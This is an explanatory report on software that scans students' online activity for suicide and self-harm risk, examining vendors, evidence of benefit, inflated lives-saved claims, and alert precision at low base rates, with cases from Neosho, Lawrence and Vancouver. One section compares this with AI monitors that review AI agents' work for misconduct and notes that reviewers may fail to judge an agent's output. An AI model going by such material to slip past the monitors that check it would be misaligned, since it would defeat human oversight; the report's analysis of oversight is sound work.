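# Automated flagging of vulnerable users: what student monitoring shows about overseeing people and AI systems

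## What student monitoring is and how it resembles AI oversight

Student monitoring uses software to scan students' searches, messages and files and to link what it finds to a named student. The software generally runs in the background while students work. Schools in the United States buy it mostly to spot signs of suicide, self-harm or planned violence. *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024), an article from the policy research institute RAND, names Bark, Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly among the sellers and connects the demand to a shortage of school psychologists, counselors and social workers.

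Nobody publishes a current count of the schools that use student monitoring software. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) cites a survey in which nine in ten secondary school teachers said their schools had it. In a 2024 Stateline news report, *Computer programs monitor students' every word in the name of safety*, GoGuardian's chief executive said about half of US public schools used the company's platforms. That figure appears to cover all GoGuardian products, so the share of schools with Beacon, its product for suicide and violence alerts, is probably smaller.

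### One search, from laptop to counselor

An elementary school student in the Colonial School District, near Wilmington, Delaware, searched for "how to die" on a school laptop. Beacon's algorithm flagged the phrase, and Meghan Feby, a school counselor in the district, got a phone call. GoGuardian's 2026 documentation describes the steps between a search and a call, though some details may have changed since this search.

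Student monitoring begins with data collection. A school that buys the service gives the vendor access to what its students do online. Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018) described Beacon as working through a browser extension on school-issued computers. According to GoGuardian, the product now covers search queries, web pages, social media, Gmail, Outlook, popular AI chat sites and other web apps. Students' homework also passes through the software.

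A machine-learning model then compares the activity with patterns it has learned from examples. GoGuardian's *How Beacon Works* explains that people with experience of mental health risks labeled those examples. The software automatically marks, or flags, activity that matches and sorts it into one of five categories. The most serious in GoGuardian's *Alert Phases* is Active Planning, for activity that may show a student preparing to self-harm, including looking up methods. Suicide Ideation covers statements such as "I want to die". The others are Self Harm, Help & Support (a student looking for a hotline, for example) and Suicide Research, for a student who seems to be gathering statistics for a class assignment. A young child who types "how to die" could be looking up methods or asking a harmless question, and the phrase alone gives little indication of which.

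If a school uses GoGuardian's optional round-the-clock service, the company's own reviewers look next, but only at Active Planning cases. GoGuardian's *24/7 Letter Template*, a sample letter for school staff, says the reviewer opens the case, decides whether it belongs in Active Planning, starts calling the school if it needs urgent action, and records whether anyone answered. If the reviewer moves the case to another category, the school gets no call. Otherwise the reviewer calls the first person on the school's list, tries again after a minute, and then moves down the list in the order the school has set in GoGuardian's *24/7 Escalation List*. Staff on the list also get an email when the software detects the activity, according to GoGuardian's *Review a Beacon 24/7 Alert*, so the vendor's review determines whether they get a call but doesn't hold back the first notice.

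Feby told Stateline that alerts reach her by email, or by phone if the risk is very high. The call about the "how to die" search suggests that it was rated very high risk. If the service worked then as it does now, a person at the vendor had also read the search and agreed with that rating.

An alert is a flag that reaches a person who must decide what to do. Beacon's alerts contain the student's name and email address, a guardian's contact details if the school has supplied them, the risk category, the web address, the relevant text and any screen captures. They also give access to the student's browsing history for the 15 minutes before and after the event. Axios reported that the window in 2018 was five minutes on either side.

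The school makes the decision. GoGuardian's *Investigate an Alert* instructs staff to compare the screenshots with the full text of the page, since worrying words may be outside the visible part of the screen. Staff should also consider context, because a term in a textbook excerpt or a creative writing assignment means something different from the same term in a search query. If they conclude that the alert was a false alarm, they should write down why before closing it. The Delaware search looks serious under that guidance because it was a bluntly worded query.

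After an alert, Feby decides whether to meet the student or call the child's home. Outside school hours, Beacon may contact someone else in the county, including the police in some districts. Feby said this student wanted information and was in no danger. Other false alarms at her school came from song lyrics and an anime-related search. She still values the program because other alerts have let her step in when a student needed it.

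### Web filtering and the federal law

Web filtering is an older and simpler practice that only blocks certain pages. It can work without anyone learning who tried to open them. O'Daffer and colleagues distinguish it from monitoring software, which scans for worrying words, traces what it finds to a particular student and shares the result with school staff.

Under the federal Children's Internet Protection Act, which Congress passed in 2000, schools and libraries that want discounted internet access through the E-rate program must certify that they filter out obscene pictures, child pornography and, on computers that minors use, pictures harmful to minors. *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*, a guide from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which issued the rules, sets out these conditions. Because the filtering requirement applies only to pictures, it does not cover a typed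 question about dying.

A school's internet safety policy must also include "monitoring the online activities of minors", but the act does not define "monitoring". The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, argues from the debates in Congress that legislators pictured a teacher or parent looking over a child's shoulder. Long afterwards, vendors developed software that scans messages and documents in the cloud. The FCC says the law does not require tracking internet use, yet CDT found through polls and interviews that school technology leaders had adopted broad monitoring software at least partly because they believed the act required it.

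CDT wants Congress to narrow the rule, so it reads the statute as an advocate. But the FCC's sentence on tracking supports the same reading. A school that buys a product like Beacon is doing more than the filtering law requires and needs some other reason to buy it.

### What the vendors offer

GoGuardian is one of several companies that monitor students. To map the industry, O'Daffer and colleagues searched GovSpend, a database of public purchasing records, and an index of education technology from the news outlet EdSurge. They found 169 candidates and dropped 148 that did not claim to monitor social media, private communications or browsing, four that did not tie alerts to individual students, and three that had gone out of business, which left 14. The team collected the text of each company's website between February and June 2024. Two coders independently checked it against a list of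 40 features, then resolved every disagreement through discussion.

Twelve of the fourteen companies reported monitoring students around the clock, wherever they are. Monitoring can continue outside school because seven companies work through the student's school account and four through software on the school's device, and students can use both at home. Ten companies said they use AI to flag activity, and six said people review what the software flags.

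Five companies reported monitoring at least some activity on computers, tablets and phones that students own, and six reported doing so on personal accounts. Eight of the fourteen companies do at least one of these. Four generate "wellness" or "risk" scores for individual students, which administrators can also view by classroom, grade or school. Two, Gaggle and Netsweeper, said they contact law enforcement "as needed" after hours.

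These numbers are based on company websites, which are partly sales material. A company may advertise a feature that works badly or leave out one that works well. Because of such omissions, the count of ten companies using AI is probably too low. The study lists GoGuardian among four companies whose sites did not make clear how they generate alerts, but Axios had already described the machine-learning algorithm in GoGuardian's Beacon in 2018. Another of the four, Sergeant Laboratories, published very little and declined to tell the researchers more.

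The study also gives every company equal weight, regardless of how many schools use it, and schools can leave features switched off. Readers therefore can't infer from "twelve of fourteen companies" what share of students are monitored around the clock. The study does establish which features schools can choose from.

### Terms for judging a monitor

With any monitoring product, each student falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the student is a real case of what the school is looking for and whether the software flags them.

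| | Real case | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the student | True positive | False positive (false alarm) |
| Software does not flag the student | False negative (missed case) | True negative |

Four measures come out of this table. The last assumes that every flag goes on to a person as an alert.

- Base rate: the share of all the students watched who are real cases. It adds up the left-hand column and divides by everybody.
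- Sensitivity: the share of real cases that the software flags, or true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives.
- False positive rate: the share of harmless students whom the software flags, or false positives divided by false positives plus true negatives.
- Precision: the share of alerts that turn out to be real cases, or true positives divided by true positives plus false positives.

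The threshold is the score or rule that determines when the software flags an item or a reviewer passes a case on. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms. GoGuardian lets schools choose a "sensitivity level" for each risk category, which raises or lowers the threshold.

The false positive rate, the share of harmless students who are flagged, is easy to confuse with precision, the share of alerts that are correct. When real cases are rare, harmless students far outnumber them, so even a low false positive rate can mean that most of the alerts a counselor receives are false alarms.

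Schools can see only the top row of the table, the students the software flagged. Staff can estimate precision by following up each alert, but sensitivity also depends on the students the software missed, who generate no alerts. GoGuardian concedes in its sample letter that Beacon cannot detect every situation in which a student is suicidal. In 2018 Beacon sent about 2,000 alerts a week across 5 million students, or one for every 2,500 students, but the number of students in danger in a given week could have been much higher or lower than the number of alerts.

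Someone also has to define what counts as a real case. The Delaware search was a false positive if the software is meant to find children in danger, but a correct alert if it is meant to find any search about dying. The same set of alerts can therefore have high or low precision, depending on the definition used.

### Why the case bears on AI

AI companies scan users' conversations with AI assistants for signs of danger. They also scan the work of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for signs of misconduct. Agents are scanned by an AI monitor, a program, often itself an AI model, that reads what another AI system does and flags what looks wrong. In both cases, the steps match those in Delaware. Software collects the record and flags part of it, a person may review the flag, and someone decides what to do. Dangerous conversations and agent misconduct are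 rare, and there are few reviewers for the volume of text. Schools have worked under similar conditions for years, with children's safety at stake and overstretched staff, and their experience shows where this process tends to fail.

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for ways that people with limited attention can supervise more activity, or harder activity, than they could check unaided. Student monitoring mainly tests the problem of volume and offers much less evidence about the problem of difficulty, which limits the comparison throughout this report. Once an alert reached Feby, she could read the search, talk to the child and form a view, all of which a trained counselor can do. A person reviewing an AI agent's work may face thousands of lines of code, or an argument in a field the agent knows better, and may be unable to tell good work from bad even with a whole day to review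 it. A counselor can also misjudge a child, because it is hard to know another person's mind, but she can at least ask the child questions.

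## Deciding whether to monitor: what is known about benefit

Schools buy products like Beacon to keep students safer. To judge whether the software will do so, a school would need to know how many deaths and injuries it prevents, how many students in danger it misses, and how often its alerts cause harm, from needless police visits to involuntary psychiatric examinations. The school would also need to estimate what the same money would achieve in counseling or routine mental health screening.

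Few student monitoring vendors disclose prices or performance, and most publish almost nothing on error rates, according to UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7*, the university's summary of research by O'Daffer and colleagues.

### What RAND heard from schools

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, released by RAND in December 2023, is the broadest outside study of the question. Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues reviewed the existing evidence and interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others, but did not test any software.

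Some of the school staff and health care providers the researchers interviewed described alerts that had identified a student at imminent risk of suicide. K-12 Dive, a trade publication, reports that the school's other prevention and mental health programs would not have identified the student in these cases. Other interviews were unfavorable. In an essay for TIME, the researchers recounted a teacher's story of a student in a mental health crisis whom the school suspended instead of sending to a counselor.

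According to the same essay, no study had followed flagged students to learn whether they were at risk, or looked for at-risk students the software had missed. The essay also reports that no one had documented how schools and police responded to alerts or what happened to the students afterwards.

Interviews can establish that helpful alerts happen, but not how often. A counselor who reaches a student in time also cannot know whether the student would otherwise have died. The RAND team therefore urged districts to track what follows each alert and vendors to share data for evaluation, according to the California School Boards Association's *New research explores the use of AI tools in identifying students*. In September 2024, Jessica Welburn Paige, one of the report's lead authors, still saw only "limited systematic evidence" that the monitoring tools work (RAND, *Equity and Social Policy*,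 2024).

### The CDC and Bark study

There is one large statistical study of school alerts, backed by the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues (2021) used records from schools that had Bark's software between July 2019 and May 2020. They identified 227 students with at least one severe alert, meaning the software had flagged a statement about an imminent or recent suicide attempt or self-harm and human reviewers had confirmed it. For each, they chose five other students at the same school, 1,135 in all, whom Bark had started monitoring on the same day and who sent a similar amount of email.

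The team then looked back at eight kinds of earlier, less serious alerts and reported the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio above 1 means students with more of that content had higher odds of a severe alert later. Each ratio below is for a roughly 2.7-fold increase in the share of a student's activity that Bark had flagged for that content.

| Earlier alerts for | Odds ratio, each kind separately | Odds ratio, allowing for the other kinds |
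|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1.82 | 1.39 |
| Low-severity suicide or self-harm content | 1.76 | 1.13 |
| Profanity | 1.70 | 1.35 |
| Sexual content | 1.50 | 1.19 |
| Cyberbullying | 1.49 | 1.12 |
| Violence | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| Hate speech | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Drugs | 1.17 | 0.96 |

In the last column, only the values for depression, profanity and sexual content differ from 1 by more than chance could easily explain. Profanity predicted a severe alert better than viewing material about suicide did. The strongest predictor was the number of different kinds of earlier alert a student had. Students with one kind had about four times the odds of a severe alert as students with none. Students with five or more kinds had 79 times the odds, though there were so few cases that the plausible range runs from 34 to 180.

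The figure of 79 is weaker evidence for monitoring than it appears, because the study's outcome was a severe alert from Bark's own system, not a recorded suicide attempt. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge that they had no health data such as hospitalizations. Bark's software also generated all eight predictors. A student who writes frankly about her feelings on a school account is likely to set off both the milder alerts and the severe one. One who confides only in friends on his own phone will set off neither, even if he is in greater danger. Matching students on how much email they sent does not remove this problem, because two students can write equally often and differ in how much they reveal.

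The study's independence is also a concern. Four of the eleven authors list Bark as their affiliation, the team ran the analysis inside Bark's systems, and Bark approved the project through its internal review process. These ties do not make the odds ratios wrong. Bark was also monitoring every student in the study, so the results cannot show whether monitored students fare better than unmonitored ones.

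### A study of suicide rates by county

*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* (2025) makes that comparison for counties instead of students. It covers 65 counties with sustained use of Beacon and 1,236 without it, from 2018 to 2022. It uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over time in the other counties from the change in the Beacon counties, so anything affecting all counties equally cancels out. The two groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

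This is better evidence than a count of alerts because its outcome is deaths. However, the method works only if rates in both groups of counties would have changed in the same way without Beacon. Rates were similar for two years before 2020, which gives modest support for that assumption, but schools then closed for different lengths of time in different places during the pandemic. Districts that buy monitoring software and keep it may also have more money, more counselors or more concern about suicide than districts that never buy it or drop it.

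An effect this large is also hard to believe from software that monitors only school accounts and devices. A county's youth suicide rate includes young people who have left school or attend one without Beacon. If half of a county's young people were in Beacon schools and the software did nothing for the rest, suicides among the monitored half would have to fall by about 53% to lower the county's rate by 26.4%.

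Evaluators of the Garrett Lee Smith program, a federal effort that trains teachers and other adults to spot young people at risk, used a design that would help in studying Beacon. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they compared 466 counties that had the program with 1,161 that had shared key characteristics beforehand, and measured each county's exposure to the program by its number of training sessions. A similar study could check whether suicides fell most where the largest share of students was monitored.

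According to the abstract, causal inferences are limited. GoGuardian (2025) announced the result in May and noted that the researchers had drawn no causal conclusion. By September, a GoGuardian press release listed the same figure as part of Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives".

### Counting lives saved

That press release also credits Beacon with having "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm." According to a footnote, this is the number of students at risk of harm that Beacon's alerts notified schools about between March 2020 and July 2024. The company therefore assumed that every student it sent an alert about would otherwise have come to physical harm.

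Gaggle publishes an annual count of lives saved. Its *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) lists 1,088 for the 2024–25 school year and 7,993 since 2019. A Gaggle press release (2019) describes the 722 students in the 2018–19 count as "actively planning or attempting suicide".

Gaggle claimed to have prevented 722 suicides in 2018–19, when it had nearly 5 million users. Suicide is very rare among young children and much more common in the late teens, so the rate for a whole school population depends on its mix of ages. A reasonable round assumption for kindergarten through twelfth grade nationally is about 4 deaths per 100,000 students a year, or about 200 among 5 million students. For Gaggle's claim to be literally true, its users would have needed an underlying suicide rate more than three and a half times the assumed national rate, even if Gaggle had prevented every death.

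Most of the 722 students would therefore probably have survived the year without an alert, though many may have been in serious distress and glad of the help. In a 2019 national survey that Sumner and colleagues cite, 18.8% of high school students said they had seriously considered attempting suicide, which is thousands of times the number who die by suicide. Finding a student who is planning suicide is worthwhile, but a school cannot count each student it finds as a death prevented.

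### Neosho, Missouri

GoGuardian's best-known success is the school district in Neosho, Missouri. EdSurge's *This Technology Helps School Counselors Better Support Student Mental Health* (2022) says the district had roughly 4,700 children and averaged two suicides a year. According to GoGuardian's *Beacon's Role in Saving Lives in Neosho Schools* (2024), eight students died in four years. After the district adopted Beacon, it reported no suicides for four years.

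We can use the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of rare, independent events, to help judge what such a fall can establish. If λ is the expected number of deaths, the probability of none is e^(−λ). For an ordinary district of Neosho's size, λ over four years is 4,700 × 4 × 0.00004, or about 0.75.

| Assumed rate per 100,000 students a year | Expected deaths in four years | Chance of no deaths |
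|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (the national average implied by GoGuardian's figures) | 0.25 | 78% |
| 4 (the national rate assumed above) | 0.75 | 47% |
| 16 (four times that rate) | 3 | 5% |
| 43 (Neosho's earlier rate, unchanged) | 8 | 0.03% |

Four years without a suicide is unremarkable, since nearly half of all districts this size would have none in that time by chance. The fall from eight deaths is harder to attribute to chance, and it suggests that Neosho's risk was unusually high and then dropped. If the underlying rate had stayed at two deaths a year, the chance of four years with none would be about one in 3,000. The earlier deaths are also unlikely to have been just bad luck, because an ordinary district of 4,700 students would see eight or more in only about one in a million four-year periods.

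The calculation does not explain the drop, and one in 3,000 overstates the case for two reasons. The first is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose Neosho's long-run rate was four times the national rate, high enough to expect three deaths in four years. The chance of eight or more would be about 1%, and a few of the country's thousands of districts will be that unlucky. Those districts look hardest for a remedy. Even if the remedy does nothing, they should expect about three deaths in the next four years, and about one in twenty of them will have none. The second reason is that a vendor with many customers can choose the most striking recovery to publicize.

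Suicides among young people also come in clusters, since one death can raise the risk for friends and classmates, so the assumption that the deaths are independent does not hold. A cluster can end without any new program, so eight deaths followed by none is less surprising than it appears from the table.

The timing is also a problem, because the deaths may have stopped before Neosho switched Beacon on in January 2020. Tracy Clements, then the district's director of counseling, dated the high rates to between 2014 and 2018 in Denver7's *New software warns adults when students search for ways to harm themselves*. Neither GoGuardian's account nor The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* gives a figure for 2019. Clements had also introduced a tip line, depression and suicide screening, formal risk assessments, on-site therapy and lessons in coping with emotions,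 and she told The Pitch that this earlier work deserves part of the credit.

Neosho's suicide risk assessments are more suggestive of a benefit. Staff carried out about 200 a year throughout, but the number of students they rated high risk fell from almost 50 in the year before Beacon to fewer than 10 after three years of using it. Clements believes Beacon let staff reach students before they were in crisis. A fading cluster, the new therapy service or a change in how counselors graded risk could also explain the drop.

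### What else the money could buy

Routine screening is the closest substitute, since it also looks for students nobody has noticed. Students fill in a questionnaire about their mood and any thoughts of suicide, and staff follow up on worrying answers. Nearly a third of US public schools require some mental health screening, according to a RAND survey of principals. Screening students in every grade is less common. In a fall 2023 survey reported by Education Week (2025), 10% of district and school leaders said their district did so.

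Screening misses students who hide how they feel, and a yearly questionnaire can miss a crisis that develops between rounds. Monitoring has an advantage in both cases. But students found by either method still need care, and about 40% of the principals in RAND's survey said it was hard to ensure that students received appropriate care. Keith Herman, an educational psychologist at the University of Missouri who helped develop a survey-based system, told The Pitch that schools also need training in how to respond and the means to help students before they reach a crisis. If a district's counselors already have a waiting list, hiring another counselor may help students more than adding another way to identify them.

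Tip lines rely on people to notice trouble. Colorado's statewide line, Safe2Tell (2026), received 29,302 reports in the 2025–26 school year. In July 2026, suicide was the most common subject, and only 8.8% of all reports came from people writing about themselves. The line can therefore pick up a student whose friends are worried but who has typed nothing revealing on a school laptop. Safe2Tell's outcome figures for that month were 134 welfare checks, 133 cases in which parents were notified and 21 referrals to counseling. Like the vendors' counts, these figures measure what adults did, not whether anyone was safer.

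The evidence that other approaches reduce deaths is also mixed. *Associations between youth suicide rates and state school personnel suicide prevention training*, by Shah-Hartman, Greenawalt and colleagues, found no association between state training requirements and changes in youth suicide rates. The evidence for the national 988 crisis line is more encouraging. The Miami Herald reports that suicides among young people ran 11% below projections in the two and a half years after its July 2022 launch, and fell most in states that answered more calls. That pattern makes it more likely that the line helped, although a projection is a weaker comparison than a control group.

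Nobody appears to have compared any of these options with monitoring software at equal cost. A district can at least add the cost of staff time for handling alerts to a vendor's quote, work out how many hours of counseling the total would pay for, and ask whether its students need the monitoring or the counseling more.

### The case for monitoring, and how to test it

Two weeks after Neosho turned Beacon on, a GoGuardian reviewer phoned Clements about a student who had searched for how much of a common medicine would be fatal. Clements could not reach the parents or the school's police officer, so she drove to the house. The girl answered the door and said she was about to kill herself, and the medicine was on the kitchen table. Her parents knew she had been depressed in the past but thought she was doing well. Clements now works for GoGuardian, which gives her a reason to tell the story.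 But her account is specific, and she had been skeptical of the software because she expected it to make more work for overloaded counselors.

Her story illustrates the best argument for monitoring, which is that some young people type into a search engine what they will not tell an adult or a friend or write on a questionnaire, and they may do so hours before an attempt. No other method a school has would have brought someone to that door on that day. Talmage Clubbs, who later became the Neosho district's director of counseling, says some students there type alarming words on purpose because they want a counselor to call them in and don't know how else to ask.

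Monitoring could also be worth having even if its benefit is much smaller than vendors claim. If it prevented one suicide in ten, it would save about 20 lives a year among 5 million students. In a single district of Neosho's size, that would be one life in roughly 50 years, too few for the district to detect in its own records. School staff would tell stories like Clements's if monitoring had a modest real benefit, but also if most of the students they reached would have survived anyway. In a letter to US senators, Gaggle (2021) quotes Susan Enfield, a superintendent in Washington State, who said "who knows what might have happened?" without an alert about a seven-year-old who was talking about self-harm.

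A randomized trial could answer her question for students as a group. Researchers would recruit districts that had already decided to buy the software and randomly assign each to start now or in two years. The waiting districts would receive the same money for counseling in the meantime, so the trial would compare monitoring with a real alternative. This would also ease the ethical objection to withholding a tool that might save lives, because the waiting districts would get help at once and the software later. Randomizing schools is workable. Sumner and colleagues cite the SEYLE trial of school suicide-prevention programs, published in *The Lancet* in 2015.

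Deaths are too rare to work well as a trial's only outcome. At 4 deaths per 100,000 students a year, a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect would need about 5.5 million student-years in each group if the effect were a 25% fall, and about 37 million if it were a 10% fall. Hospital treatment for self-harm is far more common. If it were 50 times as common as death, the trial would need about 110,000 student-years in each group for a 25% fall and about 750,000 for a 10% fall. The real numbers would be higher because students in the same district resemble one another.

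The researchers would have to take these outcomes from hospital and death records for every student, flagged or not. Using school records would bias the comparison, because monitored schools would find more self-harm by looking for it. The researchers could also match the hospital records to the software's logs to count the injured students it missed. The same trial should count police visits, psychiatric examinations and suspensions in both groups, so that a district could compare the harm with any injuries prevented.

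## Setting the alert threshold: false alarms, missed cases and rare events

A district that buys monitoring software has to decide how readily the software should raise an alert. The rarer real cases are, the harder it is to catch them without overwhelming counselors with alerts about harmless essays and song lyrics.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Precision, the share of alerts that are real cases, depends on the base rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate:

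precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all students who are real cases and get flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all students who get flagged but aren't real cases.

In a hypothetical district of 10,000 students, 20 are at serious risk in a given month, a base rate of 0.2%. Software with 80% sensitivity flags 16 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 100 of the other 9,980 students, so only 16 of about 116 alerts are correct.

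| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Real cases flagged | Real cases missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 16 | 4 | about 100 | 14% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 16 | 4 | about 10 | 62% |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 1 | 499 | under 4% |

A vendor could fairly call the product in the last row "95% accurate" because it correctly classifies 95% of the students at risk and 95% of the harmless ones, yet more than 96 of every 100 alerts are false. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99.8% accurate in this district, because it would be right about all 9,980 harmless students. Accuracy is therefore close to useless for comparing products, and a school should ask for sensitivity and the false positive rate separately.

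Precision here depends mostly on the false positive rate. If the product in the top row caught all 20 students at risk, its precision would rise only from 14% to 17%, whereas cutting its false positive rate by 90% would raise precision to 62%.

The same arithmetic applies in medical research. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and the false positive rate from 5% to 9%, which gave a precision of 6% to 17%. For self-injury among adolescents, *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* reports a similar sensitivity (51%) and false positive rate (4%).

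Spittal and colleagues also calculated how one hypothetical algorithm would perform in different populations. The algorithm is ten times as likely to flag a real case as a non-case. Among patients recently discharged after self-harm, 16% of whom harm themselves again within a year, 66% of its warnings would be correct. For suicide in the general population, where the yearly rate is about 0.01%, 0.1% would be correct. Predicting an event months ahead is harder than recognizing that a student is typing about suicide now, so these error rates do not carry over to school software. The base rate still matters there, because a tool with the same error rates will produce a smaller share of correct alerts when real cases are rarer.

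The review also finds that many researchers test tools on a sample in which half the people are real cases. Precision in such a sample can be very high, which makes a tool look better than it is. A school that sees an impressive precision figure should ask what share of the test sample were real cases.

### Alerts in Lawrence, Kansas

Lawrence's school district began using Gaggle in November 2023. The software sorts what it finds into three levels: "violations" such as profanity produce no alert, "questionable content" produces a non-urgent alert, and a "possible student situation" prompts an immediate phone call. In the first few weeks Gaggle made 408 detections, of which 188 became alerts and nine were urgent, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*.

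The best public figures on false alarms come from *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), which reports an Associated Press analysis of the district's records. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework. In one photography class, officials called students to the principal's office over suspected nudity in their photos. The photos had automatically disappeared from the students' Google Drives, but some students had copies on their own devices that showed the alert was a false alarm. The district later adjusted the settings.

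By the officials' count, precision was a little over one-third. That is higher than the 14% in the hypothetical district, but the two numbers measure different things. Gaggle's "questionable content" includes cyberbullying, graphic stories and references to suicide without an imminent threat, so an alert could be a genuine issue without anyone being in serious danger. No outside clinician checked the officials' judgments, and an official may have closed a case because a frightened student denied everything, or kept one open out of caution.

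The Lawrence figures also cannot be used to estimate missed cases. A product that caught every student in danger and one that caught a tenth of them could both have sent 1,200 alerts, two-thirds of them nonissues. In 2024 Budington filed a records request, *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, asking the district for any audit of whether the software worked. The district had none and offered a summary of alert counts instead. Gaggle declined to answer fully, citing intellectual property.

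LHS Budget's *School board renews AI surveillance software for $53,000* (2024) quotes board member Yolanda Franklin asking whether the district could "fine tune it so that every class that has a project is not flagged". The district had already agreed to stop scanning journalism students. That ended false alarms from their reporting, but it also meant the software could no longer flag a journalism student in danger.

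In the summer of 2025, the Lawrence school district switched from Gaggle, over which current and former students are suing it, to a similar product, ManagedMethods. By March 2026, the district had still not released most of its records on the change, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence Public Schools delays public records for months, wants $13K for fulfillment* (2026). So outsiders cannot tell whether the new settings or the new product reduced false alarms.

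### Alerts in Vancouver, Washington

In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle sent alerts about nearly 2,200 students, roughly 10% of the district, between October 2023 and October 2024. At the district's arts school, the share was about 1 in 4. Bryan and Lurye (2025) report these figures in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, which also draws on student documents that the district released by mistake. Gaggle flagged more than 1,000 documents for suicide and almost 800 for threats of violence. Many alerts were serious, but others came from an essay on consent, a silly chat between friends and a short story with a mildly violent scene.

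A small monthly false positive rate can add up to this many students over a year. If 1% of harmless students draw a false alarm each month, and each month's errors fall on students at random, about 10% will have had at least one after ten months. Vancouver's monthly rate could be higher or lower than 1%, since some of its alerts were correct and the same students may set off the software repeatedly.

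An alert rate of 10% also doesn't show by itself that the threshold is too low. In the national survey that Sumner and colleagues cite, 18.8% of high school students had seriously considered suicide, so a district that wants to find all of them should expect to flag more than a tenth of its older students. If it wants to find only students in immediate danger, 10% is far too many. The arts school's rate is also ambiguous. Students there may write more fiction and poetry on dark subjects, or more of them may be struggling, and we can't tell which from the alert count alone.

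### Word lists and models that read context

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed cases, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both requires software that is better at recognizing what a student meant.

A plain keyword filter is the crudest approach. The Lawrence school district kept its old filter running beside Gaggle, and the filter made 546,572 detections in the time Gaggle made its first 408. A district spokesperson told the Lawrence Journal-World that most of the filter's detections were false because it cannot determine context. Nobody reported checking whether the filter had caught any real cases that Gaggle missed.

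A word list can do much better if researchers build it around the way teenagers write. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) recorded what young people in their studies typed on their own phones. Human coders labeled 171,468 entries from 22 teenagers and found 749 (0.44%) related to suicide. The team compared its own list, which included slang such as "kms" (kill myself), with GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, given a few examples. Both caught 86% of the suicide-related entries. Of the entries the list flagged, 57% were related to suicide, compared with 36% for the model.

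That gap comes from a small difference in false positive rates, roughly 0.3% for the list and 0.7% for the model. In a younger group at lower risk, only 0.06% of entries were about suicide, and a larger share of the same list's flags were false.

Counting every entry about suicide as a real case is also too loose. Among the suicide-related entries in one group of participants, an estimated 14.5% expressed genuine, current, first-person suicidal thoughts or behavior, while about 20% were jokes or exaggeration ("missed the bus kms"). Only 53% of the entries that the list flagged in this group were about suicide, so roughly 8 in 100 flagged entries showed the genuine thoughts or behavior a counselor would most want to find. GPT-4o mini caught only 65% of these genuine cases, and about two-thirds of the entries it picked were false alarms.

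Surrounding messages help only somewhat with this harder task. In *Triaging Casual From Critical*, Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on private Instagram messages donated by young people. It was 99% accurate at recognizing messages about self-harm or suicide, but 89% accurate at separating personal disclosures from exaggeration and talk about other people. Giving it 15 to 20 messages of conversation raised the second figure to 91%, because a friend's reply often showed whether the writer was joking. Even then, it recognized only 79% of personal disclosures. Its most common mistake, accounting for 39 of the 83 errors the team listed, was to classify a real disclosure as exaggeration. In a school, that mistake would leave a student in danger without an alert.

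The 99% precision also depends on the test's high base rate. The published scores imply that about 40% of the test messages concerned self-harm or suicide. If the share were 0.44%, as it was on the teenagers' phones, the model's precision would drop to around 40%, give or take 15 points because the published scores are rounded.

### How recent tests compare

Two other tests of language models give enough detail to compare. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), researchers trained models on Arabic calls and their English machine translations, then tested the models on 60 calls, 18 of which were high-risk. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that reviews conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. Clinicians who did not know the model's classifications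 read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

In the table, the last column applies each tool's sensitivity and false positive rate to the hypothetical district's base rate of 0.2%.

| Tool | Real cases in the test | Sensitivity | Precision in the test | Precision at a 0.2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth word list (Bloom and colleagues) | 0.44% | 86% | 57% | 38% |
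| GPT-4o mini (Bloom and colleagues) | 0.44% | 86% | 36% | 20% |
| Model reviewing Ash conversations (Stamatis and colleagues) | 1% | 100% (6 of 6) | 55% (6 of 11) | 19% |
| English helpline model | 30% | 89% (16 of 18) | 73% (16 of 22) | 1.2% |
| Arabic helpline model | 30% | 67% (12 of 18) | 80% (12 of 15) | 1.8% |

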